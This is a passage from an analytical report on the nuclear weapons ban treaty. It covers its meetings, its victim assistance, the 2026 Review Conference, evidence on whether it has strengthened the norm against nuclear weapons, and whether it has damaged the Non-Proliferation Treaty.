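Austria and Ireland also cooperate with NATO without belonging to it, and they joined the treaty, so it did not force Sweden and Switzerland to refuse. The Swedish and Swiss governments wanted to keep open the possibility of help from a nuclear-armed ally in an emergency, which is close to what umbrella states already have. This suggests that the ban deters countries from joining if they think they may one day want a nuclear guarantee, as well as those that already have one.

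Australia is the umbrella state that has come closest to joining. In 2018 the Labor Party promised to sign and ratify the treaty if it won government, subject to conditions that included an effective way to verify compliance. Since Labor took power in May 2022, Australia has sent observers to meetings of the parties and stopped voting against the treaty at the UN, but it has not signed.

The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons, has a different difficulty. Its government voted for the treaty but has objected to its placing the main burden of helping victims on the affected country. The United States is also responsible for the islands' defence, though it has the same responsibility for Palau, which ratified in 2018.

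### The meetings, and why NATO observers stopped coming

The parties first met in Vienna in June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine and began hinting that it might use nuclear weapons. They condemned all nuclear threats, "explicit or implicit", without naming Russia. The wording suited a treaty that treats all nuclear-armed states alike, but it disappointed governments that wanted Russia named. The parties also adopted the Vienna Action Plan, a list of fifty actions. Its subjects include recruiting new members, helping victims, verifying disarmament and taking account of how nuclear weapons harm women and men differently, according to *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます* (Kawasaki, 2026), a Japanese campaigner's preview of the Review Conference. Small groups of governments work on these subjects between meetings.

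The parties met again in New York in late 2023, with Mexico presiding, and in March 2025, with Kazakhstan presiding. In 2023 they asked Austria to lead consultations on how other countries' nuclear weapons threaten the parties' security. Reaching Critical Will's *TPNW Meeting of States Parties sets out the next phase of work* reports that in 2025 the parties adopted a declaration and made decisions on the trust fund for victims, the scientific advisers and the date of the Review Conference.

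States outside the treaty may attend the parties' meetings as observers. They can speak and submit papers but cannot vote. Four NATO members observed the 2022 meeting in Vienna: Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway. Finland and Sweden, which had just applied to join the alliance, observed as well. Belgium, Germany and Norway returned in 2023, but none of the four attended in 2025.

Some of these governments attended the meetings because of domestic politics. Germany's governing parties promised in their 2021 coalition agreement to observe, and Norway's new centre-left government made a similar promise that year. Both said at the meetings that they did not intend to join the treaty. According to *Norway Skips UN Nuclear Ban Talks* (Teige, 2026), Norway told the 2023 meeting that its attendance was not a step towards signing and that it fully supported NATO's nuclear deterrence.

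Their reasons for leaving were mostly about Russia. Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said he had kept observers away in 2025 because of heightened threats and the need for NATO unity. In October 2026 he told parliament that it was still valuable to be present where governments discuss disarmament, but five days before the Review Conference he said he had not decided whether to send anyone. Campaigners at the conference reported that no Norwegian delegation was there when it opened. Germany had ruled out attending in advance. Presse Augsburg's *Deutschland nimmt nicht an Atomwaffenverbotskonferenz teil* quotes the foreign ministry as saying that Russia's war showed that nuclear deterrence was indispensable. ICAN and 37 other groups had asked the foreign minister in an open letter to send a delegation.

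The Russian threat explains why these governments would not join, but it explains less well why they stopped observing, since Germany and Norway attended two meetings after the invasion while still rejecting the treaty. By 2025 the political value of attending had changed. European governments wanted to show both Moscow and a less predictable Washington that the alliance was united, and even a delegation with no vote could look like doubt about deterrence. The parties lost a chance to argue with the alliance members they most wanted to persuade. They may also have lost money, because observers share the cost of the meetings under a formula based on UN contributions, and Germany contributes far more to the UN budget than any party does.

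### Helping victims and cleaning up test sites

Helping people harmed by nuclear weapons is the work that parties can do most fully without the nuclear-armed states. Kazakhstan and Kiribati, both former test sites, have led it since 2022. Kazakhstan estimates that Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk exposed more than 1.3 million people to fallout (Kommersant, *Конференция стран—участниц ДЗЯО пройдет без представителей ядерных держав*). A Kazakh law has given recognised victims payments and other benefits since 1992, so this help predates the treaty. Kiribati, where Britain and the United States carried out dozens of tests in the 1950s and 1960s, has far less money and expertise. Pacific governments were already pressing for assistance to survivors when the parties first met (PINA, *Pacific states push for TPNW assistance to nuclear survivors*, 2022).

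A government must first decide who counts as a victim. KU's *Hiroshimasta Kiribatille*, a Finnish report on a UN meeting in September 2026, explains why this is contentious. Japan pays for health care for officially recognised survivors of the atomic bombings, but people exposed outside the official boundaries cannot get the same support. In the Algerian Sahara, where France tested nuclear weapons, nomadic families moved away or went on living on contaminated land. Records of their movements are likely to be poor, and many illnesses caused by radiation can also have other causes. Algeria has monitored the test sites. However, it has signed but not ratified the treaty, so Article 6 does not yet oblige it to help the victims or clean up the land.

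The parties' main project is an international trust fund. Teige describes a proposal to the Review Conference for a UN fund that would collect voluntary contributions for medical and other assistance and for environmental clean-up. A committee would negotiate the operating rules and a later meeting would adopt them, so even if the conference approves the fund, it would not start paying for projects right away. Before the conference opened, Kommersant noted that it was unclear who would pay and how much.

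That question could decide whether the fund matters. Most parties are small or poor, and the countries that carried out the tests have no duty under the treaty to contribute. But governments that reject the ban can still support its work on victims and clean-up. When Kazakhstan and Kiribati took a resolution on the subject to the General Assembly in 2023, most NATO members voted for it, and only Britain, France, Russia and North Korea voted against. It is unclear whether the supporters outside the treaty would also give money.

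### Preparing for a nuclear-armed member

At their first meeting the parties decided that a state hosting another country's nuclear weapons must have them removed within ninety days of joining, and that a state with its own must destroy them within ten years. The United States could meet the ten-year deadline if it worked as fast as it did in the 1990s, when it dismantled more than a thousand warheads in some years, but not at its recent pace. In 2023 it dismantled 69, while it had about 3,750 in its stockpile and some 2,000 more waiting for dismantlement.

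The parties have not yet designated an international authority to verify disarmament, though Mexico and New Zealand have led discussions on what it should do and which technologies its inspectors would need. There is little urgency because no nuclear-armed state is set to disarm. The parties could at least settle how the authority would make decisions and who would pay for it.

The parties also created a Scientific Advisory Group, which has produced more tangible results. In recommendations published by Nuclear Ban Daily (2025), the group urged the parties to develop their own ability to analyse nuclear forces and to seek new studies through the General Assembly, because the last UN review of developments in nuclear weapons dated from 1991. The Assembly has since set up an independent panel on the effects of nuclear war, and the World Health Organization has a mandate to update its own assessment.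 IPPNW (2026), the international physicians' group from which ICAN grew, welcomed both studies at the Review Conference. It asked the parties to renew the advisory group's mandate and keep health experts in the group. This work gives small governments independent evidence but doesn't require nuclear-armed states to reveal anything.

### The first Review Conference

The first Review Conference opened at UN headquarters in New York on 30 November 2026, with Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa as its president. VietnamPlus' *Désarmement nucléaire* reported that representatives from more than a hundred countries attended. None of the nine nuclear-armed states had planned to attend. Mabhongo wanted the parties to review five years of work and agree on practical priorities for the next five (Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026)).

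VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* describes broad support among the parties for recruiting more members, developing verification and helping victims, along with concern about the modernisation of nuclear arsenals and the use of artificial intelligence in nuclear command systems. Vietnam wanted to recruit through regional contacts and the nuclear-weapon-free zones. This is a sensible way to reach the sixteen African signatories that have yet to ratify, but it would do little to bring in umbrella states.

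The sharpest criticism came from a supporter, the Arms Control Association. Its statement *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), which Libby Flatoff delivered to the conference, credits the treaty with reinforcing norms but says it has not put adequate pressure on the nuclear-weapon states. Flatoff asked the parties to use their ordinary diplomacy, including in the Security Council, to press for a freeze on the size of nuclear forces, renewed talks between Washington and Moscow, and continued restraint on testing. The ban's opponents had long preferred partial measures of this kind, which would give parties such as Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa something to ask of nuclear-armed governments that will not discuss joining.

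The conference's largest practical decisions were whether to create the trust fund and how to renew the Scientific Advisory Group, whose role and membership were due for revision. Delegates were to settle both in a final document on 4 December, but press coverage up to that day did not report whether they had adopted one.

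## Has the treaty strengthened the norm against nuclear weapons?

Supporters of the TPNW claim that it has strengthened the norm against nuclear weapons, which was supposed to lead to disarmament later. They do not claim that it has removed any warheads. Nobody can observe a norm directly, so the claim has to rest on what governments, investors and citizens say and do.

Such behaviour is better evidence of a norm when a government gives something up to follow it, when violators hide or excuse their conduct, or when other states penalise them. Ireland gives up nothing when it condemns nuclear weapons, because it never wanted any. In 1997 the political scientist Jeffrey Legro proposed judging a norm by how precisely it defines what is forbidden, how well it has survived challenges, and how widely governments accept it. The ban treaty clearly made the norm more precise, but it is harder to show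 that the norm has become more durable or gained acceptance among states outside the treaty.

The treaty also addresses three different norms. The norm against using nuclear weapons is by far the oldest. Nina Tannenwald, who traced its influence on American decisions since 1945, calls it the nuclear taboo. The norm against possessing them comes mainly from the NPT, which exempts five states. A norm against relying on an ally's weapons hardly existed outside the disarmament movement before 2017. Evidence that governments abhor nuclear use is therefore of little help in judging the other two norms, which the treaty was meant to change most.

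### What governments say about nuclear threats

The supporters' best evidence comes from 2022. In June, the treaty's members declared in Vienna that any use or threat of use of nuclear weapons violates international law, and condemned all nuclear threats "irrespective of the circumstances". Five months later, the G20 leaders declared in Bali that "the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible". Six nuclear-armed states, including Russia, belong to the G20. The leaders repeated the sentence in New Delhi in September 2023.

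The Bali sentence went further than the five nuclear-weapon states had gone in January 2022, when they affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". That formula, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first used in 1985, rejects fighting a nuclear war but leaves room for threatening one. The Bali sentence covers threats and makes no exception for self-defence. Indonesia, which hosted the summit, had signed the ban treaty, and Mexico and South Africa were already parties, so their delegates could have brought the Vienna wording to the summit.

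But Russia had spent most of the year between these two statements hinting that it might use nuclear weapons in Ukraine, which is enough to explain why other governments spoke out against nuclear threats. China and India, which stayed outside the treaty, had their own reasons for objecting to such threats. Xi Jinping publicly opposed them when the German chancellor visited Beijing twelve days before the Bali declaration. The treaty's members may still have supplied some of the declaration's language.

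The sentence also did not bind anyone for long. Russia accepted it twice and then revised its nuclear doctrine in November 2024. Kristensen and Korda (2026) judge in *World nuclear forces*, the annual survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that the revision appeared to widen the circumstances in which Russia could use nuclear weapons. The Western nuclear powers could accept the sentence because they do not regard deterrence as a threat of the kind it condemns.

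The treaty's members have sharpened their criticism of nuclear deterrence. In their declaration of March 2025, they described deterrence as resting on the existence of nuclear risk and rejected the idea that a state can behave responsibly with nuclear weapons. MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi* (2025) calls the declaration the strongest condemnation of deterrence that any multinational forum had issued. This is a real norm against relying on nuclear weapons, but the states that declared it were not relying on anyone's. Elsewhere the trend was in the opposite direction. Africanews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said at the opening of the 2026 Review Conference that nuclear weapons were "increasingly prominent" in security doctrines and political rhetoric.

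### The UN panel on the effects of nuclear war

A new UN study of the effects of nuclear war can be traced to the treaty with more confidence. The treaty's Scientific Advisory Group recommended the study in 2023. In 2024 Ireland and New Zealand, both parties to the treaty, brought a resolution for it to the General Assembly's First Committee. The committee approved the resolution on 1 November by 144 votes to 3, with 30 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it that December.

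The resolution created an independent panel of 21 scientists to examine the physical and social effects of a nuclear war, both locally and worldwide, from the first days to the following decades. The panel is due to report in 2027 and could help settle the dispute about how much soot burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere.

France, Russia and the United Kingdom cast the three votes against the panel. Britain argued that the devastating consequences were already well known, an objection also raised at the humanitarian conferences ten years earlier. China voted in favour and the United States abstained. The 144 votes in favour are almost twice the number of parties to the treaty, so the members' agenda appeals to states that have not joined. But a government can vote for research without taking a position on possession or deterrence, and a state could support the panel because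 it wants to know how bad the war it is trying to deter would be.

### Arsenals, doctrine and new stationing

The world's total of nuclear warheads has kept falling, from about 13,080 in January 2021, when the treaty took effect, to 12,187 five years later. Supporters can cite this decline, but Kristensen and Korda attribute it entirely to Russia and the United States dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number of warheads available for military use is rising, and stood at about 9,745 in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year before. About 4,012 of these were deployed on missiles or at bases with aircraft, compared with SIPRI's estimate of 3,825 in January 2021. Part of the latest increase comes from new information about Russian deployments. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on high alert.

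No nuclear-armed state is preparing to give up its weapons. SIPRI's researchers found that all nine were strengthening their arsenals in 2025. China's grew from about 600 warheads to 620, and India's reached about 190. Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260 in March 2021, two months after the ban treaty entered into force. In March 2026 Emmanuel Macron announced the first increase in the French arsenal since 1992. With New START gone, American and Russian strategic forces have no binding limits for the first time since 1972, as the president of the General Assembly noted (UA.News, *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN*, 2026).

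Spending has risen faster than the number of warheads. The nine nuclear-armed states spent 119 billion dollars on nuclear weapons in 2025, 19 per cent more than in 2024, according to ICAN figures reported in *US leads record rise in spending on nuclear arsenals, campaign group says* (Le Poidevin, 2026). Reuters' *World’s nine nuclear-armed states hike spending on nukes by 19%* (2026) lists the United States as the largest spender, with 69.2 billion dollars, followed by China with 13.5 billion, Britain with 12.6 billion and Russia with 9.5 billion. These are estimates from public information, which is scarce in several of the nine countries. The totals reflect inefficiency as well as commitment to the weapons. The new American land-based missile, the Sentinel, will cost about 81 per cent more than first projected, partly because of poor work by contractors.

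The norm against stationing nuclear weapons abroad has not grown stronger either. The president of Belarus says his country hosts dozens of Russian nuclear warheads. If he is right, this is the first time since the Cold War that Russia has placed them outside its territory. Kristensen and Korda found no conclusive public images of warheads in Belarus, but Russia has shown its nuclear-capable Oreshnik missiles operating there. Britain announced in June 2025 that it would buy twelve aircraft able to carry American nuclear bombs, which would make it the sixth host in NATO's sharing arrangements. Polish officials have said they want to host American nuclear weapons, and Finland and Sweden have signalled that they might accept them in wartime.

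The treaty's defenders can reasonably reply that governments started many of these programmes before 2017, when submarines and missiles from the Cold War were already wearing out. The causes Kristensen and Korda list include ageing equipment, lobbying, the lack of arms control treaties and, above all, the wish to be able to retaliate after an attack. A treaty without the nuclear-armed states could hardly have removed those causes within five years. This reply means that the treaty is not to blame for the build-up, but also that stigma has so far been too weak to influence governments' decisions about their arsenals.

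The norm against use looks healthier. Russia has not used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, despite heavy losses. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases thought to have nuclear missions, and both countries took steps to keep the fighting conventional. The treaty's supporters can fairly say that this restraint is consistent with a taboo against nuclear use, but it is also consistent with deterrence, at least between India and Pakistan. The taboo was also more than seventy years old when the treaty was adopted, so neither case shows that the treaty strengthened it.

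### Banks and pension funds

For a while, the treaty's clearest success seemed to be in discouraging investment in nuclear weapons producers. Muñoz reported in *260 profiteers from the nuclear weapons industry* that the number of financial institutions with significant exposure to these companies had fallen by a quarter since the treaty took effect. Other institutions had public policies against such investments. Altiorem's *Moving away from mass destruction* summarises a study that profiled 109 institutions and described their policies as part of the norm established by the TPNW.

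The next count reversed the trend. In *Investing in the Arms Race*, the latest report from PAX and ICAN, Muñoz and Snyder (2026) found 301 institutions with ties to 25 producers. The table combines the report's financial data with the number of institutions in each earlier edition.

| Data set | Institutions | Shares and bonds held | Loans and underwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 306 | $461 billion | $286 billion |
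| 2023 | 287 | $477 billion | $276 billion |
| 2024 | 260 | $514 billion | $270 billion |
| 2025 | 301 | $709 billion | $300 billion |

The value of the holdings rose even while the number of institutions fell, so some investors were leaving while others invested more or held shares that rose in value. Much of the jump in value in 2025 probably reflects higher share prices for defence companies. The list of producers also changes slightly between editions, and the figures again cover whole companies. None of this explains away the increase of 41 institutions. The total is now almost the same as the 298 that campaigners found in 2013, before the treaty existed, though that survey used a different list of companies.

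Several institutions explained why they had changed their minds. The Danish pension fund PFA used to exclude companies that made parts for nuclear weapons. Its head of responsible investment, Rasmus Bessing, told the pensions magazine IPE that the policy had kept it from investing in firms such as Airbus and Boeing, which earn only a very small share of their revenue from such parts. He also said that some customers now considered it irresponsible not to invest in weapons. European Pensions' *PFA boosts defence investments tenfold after exclusion policy revised* reported that the change allowed the fund to buy shares in companies supplying Europe's nuclear forces. AkademikerPension, another Danish fund, stopped excluding European arms makers over nuclear links, and its chief executive cited Russia's war and Europe's isolation from Washington (European Pensions' *AkademikerPension relaxes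 restrictions on arms manufacturers to support European defence efforts*).

PFA relaxed its exclusion of nuclear weapons makers but still excludes makers of cluster munitions, even though the war and the political pressure to invest in defence were the same in both cases. Denmark has joined the cluster munitions convention but rejects the nuclear ban. The European Commission made the same distinction in a December 2025 notice on which weapons are unacceptable in sustainable finance. The notice lists antipersonnel mines, cluster munitions, and chemical and biological weapons, and explicitly leaves out nuclear weapons. Earlier that year, twelve European financial institutions had asked for a wider definition.

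Some investors use the older Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), rather than the ban, to decide which nuclear companies are acceptable. Allianz Global Investors, a German firm, now lets its sustainable funds invest in nuclear weapons activities that fall within the NPT, according to Insurance Journal's *Allianz Global Investors Scraps Nuclear, Military Exclusions to Back Europe Rearmament* (2025). In practice, this favours the five nuclear-weapon states, whose special status the ban was meant to challenge.

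Some investors still treat nuclear weapons as off limits. In a survey of fund managers by the investment bank Jefferies, 38 per cent said they could not hold shares in makers of nuclear weapons, while 34 per cent allowed investment in nuclear weaponry. Bloomberg Government's *Jefferies Says Investors Boost ‘Nuclear Exposure’* (2026) quotes the bank's analysts calling nuclear weapons "the most contentious boundary". Ireland's state investment fund excludes nuclear weapons, along with mines and cluster munitions (The Irish Times' *Investor qualms ease on weapons makers as global conflicts rise* (2026)). Only three of the 301 institutions on the list, all South African, came from a country that had joined the ban. But the treaty's members include few of the world's financial centres, so their near-absence from the list is weaker evidence of the treaty's influence than it seems.

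Norway's state pension fund will be the most important test of the norm. It adopted ethical guidelines in 2004, thirteen years before the treaty, so its nuclear exclusions cannot be credited to the ban. In November 2025 parliament suspended the guidelines pending a committee review, and it is due to vote on new ones in June 2027. Norway buys equipment from some of the companies its fund is barred from owning. ICAN (2026) told the committee that doing business with a company does not oblige a country to profit from everything the company does, and that other investors use the Norwegian guidelines as a model. If they do, they would also copy a decision to drop the nuclear exclusions.

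### Debate within umbrella states

The treaty opened a debate that allied governments would have preferred to avoid. Belgium's 2020 coalition agreement promised to examine how the TPNW could give new impetus to disarmament, which was unusual language for a country that hosts American nuclear bombs. That September, 56 former presidents, prime ministers and ministers from NATO countries, Japan and South Korea, including two former NATO secretaries-general, published a letter urging their countries to join. By 2022, after promises by Australia's Labor Party and decisions by the German and Norwegian governments to observe the treaty's meetings, it was respectable in several umbrella states to argue for the ban.

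The treaty gained respectability, but policy did not change. The letter's signatories were out of office, and politicians tend to find nuclear disarmament easier to support once they are no longer responsible for an alliance.

Since then the debate has shifted towards relying more on nuclear weapons. The most striking case is Sweden, which voted for the treaty in 2017. In October 2025 its aircraft took part in NATO's annual nuclear exercise in a conventional supporting role, and three months later its prime minister said that Sweden had begun talking to France and Britain about possible nuclear cooperation. Muñoz and Snyder report that France has opened similar talks with Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Poland, and that these could lead to joint exercises or to France temporarily basing nuclear-capable aircraft in those countries. These governments are worried about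 Russia and no longer sure they can rely on the United States.

A norm has to be judged partly by how it holds up under pressure, though it would be unfair to blame the treaty for not preventing a war in Europe. Criticising reliance on nuclear weapons was politically easy only while few Europeans expected to need protection. When that changed, none of these governments seems to have treated the ban as a reason to hold back. Austria and Ireland, which face some of the same dangers, have stayed in the treaty, so membership may hold a government to the norm better than exposure to the debate does. But they may have joined because they already felt less need for nuclear protection.

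### Public opinion

Campaigners often say that allied governments are ignoring their own citizens, and opinion polls generally support this claim. The polls don't show whether people have thought much about the treaty or would still favour it after hearing the case against it. Survey experiments help with the second question. Researchers randomly assign people to read different messages, so they can attribute differences between the groups' answers to what each group read.

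Stephen Herzog, Jonathon Baron and Rebecca Davis Gibbons surveyed 1,219 people in the United States for a study published in *The Journal of Politics*. They tested the kinds of objection that the American government had made, such as that the ban would harm security or existing institutions, along with cues about what other people thought of the treaty. They assumed that the disarmament norm was popular, and found that both the arguments and social pressure could turn opinion against the treaty. American support was therefore real but vulnerable, and a president who wanted to oppose the treaty could probably win over part of the public by explaining why.

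The same researchers, with Baron as first author, surveyed 1,333 people in Japan for a study published in 2020. About 75 per cent supported joining the treaty, 17.7 per cent were opposed and the rest were undecided. Support was above half in every demographic group. Policy arguments and social pressure could reduce support, but did not produce a majority against the treaty. Japan's history makes this level of support less surprising. The case also shows how little such support can achieve, since the Japanese government has rejected the treaty since 2017 without losing power because of it.

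Dutch support for joining the treaty was more conditional. Michal Onderco, Michal Smetana, Sico van der Meer and Tom Etienne asked people in the Netherlands when they would want their country to join, not only whether they would. Respondents much preferred joining alongside nuclear-armed states or other NATO members to joining alone. A yes-or-no poll would miss this condition, which is close to the Dutch government's own position in 2017. On this evidence, many Dutch citizens want everyone to give up nuclear weapons, a goal few governments would dispute.

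Opinion can also change quickly. In June 2022, four months after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 52 per cent of respondents to a poll for the German broadcaster ARD favoured keeping or adding to the American nuclear weapons in Germany, and 39 per cent wanted them removed. Onderco, Smetana and Etienne compared surveys from before and after the invasion and found that Germans and Dutch people had become more hawkish about nuclear weapons. In South Korea, 71 per cent already wanted their country to have nuclear weapons, according to a poll that the Chicago Council on Global Affairs published days before the invasion.

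Even the norm against use may be weaker among the public than the long record of non-use suggests. In a 2015 experiment, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which a ground invasion would kill 20,000 American soldiers. More than half preferred a nuclear strike on an Iranian city that would kill 100,000 civilians. The experiment predates the treaty, so it can't show whether the treaty has changed attitudes. But it suggests that people who dislike nuclear weapons in general may accept their use in a particular crisis, and polls about the treaty measure only the general attitude.

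### What would have happened without the treaty?

We can't observe how the norm would have fared if the 2017 conference had never met, and the usual substitutes for that comparison work badly. Comparing members with non-members mostly measures differences that existed before the treaty, since the states that joined had no nuclear weapons and mostly belonged to nuclear-weapon-free zones. Comparing the years before and after 2021 is complicated by the war in Ukraine, which began thirteen months after the treaty entered into force and moved almost every indicator toward a weaker norm. Supporters can argue that things would have been worse without the ban, and the available evidence can't rule that out.

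One way to look for an effect is to trace a particular decision back to its causes. This works for the UN panel, because the recommendation, the sponsors and the votes are all on record, but it works poorly for the G20 sentence. Another way is to compare how one institution, such as PFA, treats different weapons. That comparison suggests that a ban influences investors mainly where their own government has accepted it, although cluster munitions are also easier to do without and account for little of the arms industry's business.

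Supporters say the treaty needs more time. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons, but the United States ratified it only in 1975, and the convention that required states to destroy them came in 1993. By that standard, a treaty in force for five years is still at an early stage. Critics, including some who support the treaty, such as the Arms Control Association, want results sooner because the danger is present now.

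The historical comparison is partly fair, but asking for patience defends some parts of the theory better than others. Nobody expected warheads to disappear within five years, but advocates did expect investors and umbrella states to move early, and both groups began to do so before turning back. A long time scale can explain slow progress, but it can explain a reversal only if the reversal is temporary, for instance if European investors restore their exclusions once the war is over.

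So far, the treaty has given its members a clearer and more demanding norm, which they have used to achieve at least one useful result at the UN. There is little sign that it has made it harder for the states that possess nuclear weapons or rely on them to keep doing so. The older taboo against using them has held, but the treaty's contribution to that is too small or too recent to detect.

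## Has the treaty damaged the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

In October 2018 the five nuclear-weapon states jointly declared that the ban treaty "contradicts, and risks undermining, the NPT". If they are right, the harm could outweigh anything the ban has achieved, because the NPT includes nearly all the countries that could build nuclear weapons but have not.

Critics claim that the ban draws diplomatic effort away from the NPT, gives states a respectable way to leave it, weakens inspections in practice, and divides the NPT's parties so badly that they can no longer agree. These four claims need separate evidence, since a review conference can fail while every inspection goes ahead as planned.

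### The critics' case and the reply

In March 2017, before a draft of the ban was available, two American arms control specialists, Adam Mount and Richard Nephew, published *A Nuclear Weapons Ban Should First Do No Harm to the NPT*. They warned that a state might leave the NPT, join the ban instead and present itself as a champion of disarmament while escaping the NPT's checks. William Potter, who directs the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, was more concerned in *Disarmament Diplomacy and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2017) that supporters and opponents of the ban would bring their dispute into the NPT's review process. In *A nuclear babel*, Heather Williams (2018) described the two sides as giving such different accounts of the ban that they hardly seemed to share a language.

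The most persuasive argument that the ban has damaged the NPT is that it has made compromise harder. NPT conferences reach agreement only when many governments accept a text that disappoints them. American allies such as Norway, Japan and the Netherlands used to help by carrying proposals between the nuclear powers and the states pressing them to disarm, but the ban made those allies take sides. A state that has declared nuclear deterrence illegitimate may also be less willing to settle for a paragraph on transparency, and a nuclear-armed government that feels condemned may be less willing to offer one. The ban could therefore contribute to a conference's failure even if the paragraph that finally blocks agreement doesn't mention it.

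Thomas Hajnoczi, an Austrian diplomat who worked on the ban, argued in *The Relationship between the NPT and the TPNW* (2020) that the two treaties complement each other. Article VI of the NPT requires states to negotiate effective measures but contains none itself, so other treaties have to supply them. The test-ban treaty also supplies such a measure, and it is not generally seen as a rival to the NPT.

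Other defenders say that the critics have reversed cause and effect, because the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty were already divided and the ban was one result. Nick Ritchie and Kjølv Egeland (2018), in *The diplomacy of resistance*, present the ban as organised resistance by states that had long objected to a nuclear order run by its most powerful members. Harald Müller and Carmen Wunderlich, in a 2020 essay in *Daedalus*, also trace it to an older conflict over disarmament.

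Hajnoczi's comparison with the test ban is only partly right. The five nuclear-weapon states helped write the test-ban treaty and signed it, whereas the prohibition treaty condemns the nuclear weapons that the NPT lets them have. More than seventy states observe both the prohibition treaty and the NPT, so the two are legally compatible, despite the argument over Article 18. But the prohibition treaty can still challenge the five politically, and only the record since 2017 can show whether that challenge has damaged the NPT.

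### Time and attention

The ban treaty's meetings take much less time than the NPT's, though they could still plausibly draw diplomats away from it, since many foreign ministries have only one or two people working on disarmament. The ban's members met three times from 2022 to 2025, for a total of 13 days, before their week-long Review Conference at the end of 2026. An NPT review cycle takes about ten weeks, with three two-week preparatory sessions and a four-week conference.

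The ban's members have also remained active in the NPT. South Africa spoke for the ban's parties and signatories at the 2025 preparatory session, according to the list of speakers in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 NPT Preparatory Committee* (2025). At the 2026 review conference, Austria, Indonesia, Mexico, the Philippines and South Africa, all parties to the ban, argued over the draft outcome paragraph by paragraph. Indonesia wanted the text to recognise that international inspectors could help to verify not only non-proliferation but also disarmament, as they had in South Africa in the 1990s (United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026)).

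Delegates at the 2025 session nearly agreed on a package of reforms to the review process. In *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting*, Kimball (2025) blames disputes among the nuclear-weapon states for the failure to agree.

The most notable proposal to hold fewer NPT meetings came from opponents of the ban. In May 2026 the Netherlands, supported by several EU members, Argentina, Australia and Canada, suggested two preparatory sessions instead of three, with the next review conference in 2030. The sponsors said this would make the process more efficient. In *The Bomb Wins Again*, Rauf (2026) suspects they also wanted to relieve pressure on NATO and weaken support for the ban, but he offers no direct evidence. The parties kept the three sessions and set the conference for 2031.

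The charge of diversion is therefore weak. The nuclear-weapon states were willing to accept little in the NPT meetings that took place, so it is also hard to see what the ban's members could have achieved with a few more weeks of them.

### Leaving one treaty for the other

No state has left the NPT for the ban. In May 2026 the United Nations counted 191 NPT parties, the same number as before the ban was adopted.

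The route that Mount and Nephew described is nevertheless open, because the ban does not require its members to belong to the NPT. Joelien Pretorius and Tom Sauer recommended it in *Ditch the NPT* (2021), arguing that non-nuclear states should abandon a treaty that had failed to bring disarmament and rely on the ban instead. No government has followed their advice. Non-nuclear states have strong reasons to stay, because the NPT commits neighbours outside the ban to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections, and countries that export nuclear technology usually expect their customers to be members.

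Iran is the party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty most openly discussing withdrawal. It voted for the ban in 2017 but never signed it, and its complaints at the 2026 conference were about the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. A government that wanted to keep the option of building a bomb would gain little from joining a treaty that forbids developing one and requires a year's notice to leave.

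A state that left the NPT for the ban treaty could perhaps gain time without safeguards. Its standard NPT safeguards agreement would lapse when it left, and on a generous reading of the ban's safeguards article, it would have eighteen months from the day the ban took effect for it to bring a new agreement into force. This is a real flaw, but so far nobody has tried to exploit it.

### Inspections since 2017

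The available figures do not suggest that the ban has weakened safeguards in practice. No member is known to have given up the Additional Protocol, which provides for stricter inspections. The United Nations' *Working paper of the President on the Final Document* (2022), the unadopted final text of that year's NPT review conference, reports that 138 NPT parties had brought the protocol into force by August 2022, 14 of them since the 2015 review conference. Over the same period, six more states brought basic safeguards agreements into force, for a total of 179. These figures cannot prove that the ban did no harm, because they do not separate its members from other states or the years after 2017 from those before.

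Military action, not the treaty, caused the inspectors' worst losses. After Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine in March 2022, the IAEA could not be sure of carrying out effective safeguards there. In Iran, Rauf notes, the agency lost its "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record inspectors use to track nuclear material, because of the attacks of 2025 and 2026.

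Some states resist stricter inspections at NPT meetings, but not all of them support the ban. In May 2026 Russia and Saudi Arabia wanted to delete wording about assurance that a country has no undeclared nuclear material. Brazil, which has signed the ban but not ratified it, asked for a single paragraph stressing that the Additional Protocol is voluntary. Brazil had refused to accept the protocol long before the ban was adopted in 2017.

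Egypt, which has not signed the ban, explained its own resistance in 2024 by arguing that the parties had agreed in 2010 to apply comprehensive safeguards and the protocol universally only after nuclear weapons were completely eliminated, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 16th meeting* (2024). Whether or not this is a fair reading of the 2010 document, it shows that some governments treat stricter inspections as a concession to trade for disarmament. Slow disarmament gives those governments a reason to resist stricter inspections whether or not a ban exists.

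### Why the last three review conferences failed

The claim about division is the most serious, because the parties have failed to agree on a final document at three review conferences in a row. Three conferences before 2015 also ended without one, and only five of the ten held from 1975 to 2022 produced one, by the count in Human Rights Now's *Report on The Tenth Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty*. But the parties had never failed three times in succession, as Elbahtimy (2026) points out in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, his account of the last day of the 2026 conference.

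| Conference | Dispute that prevented agreement | States at the centre | How the ban figured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | A proposed conference on a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction | The United States, with Britain and Canada, against a plan backed by Egypt and other Arab states | No treaty yet, but 107 states had endorsed the Humanitarian Pledge by the last day |
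| 2022 | Wording on the Zaporizhzhia plant | Russia against Ukraine and its supporters | One paragraph of the draft recorded the treaty's main dates; its members criticised the draft as too weak |
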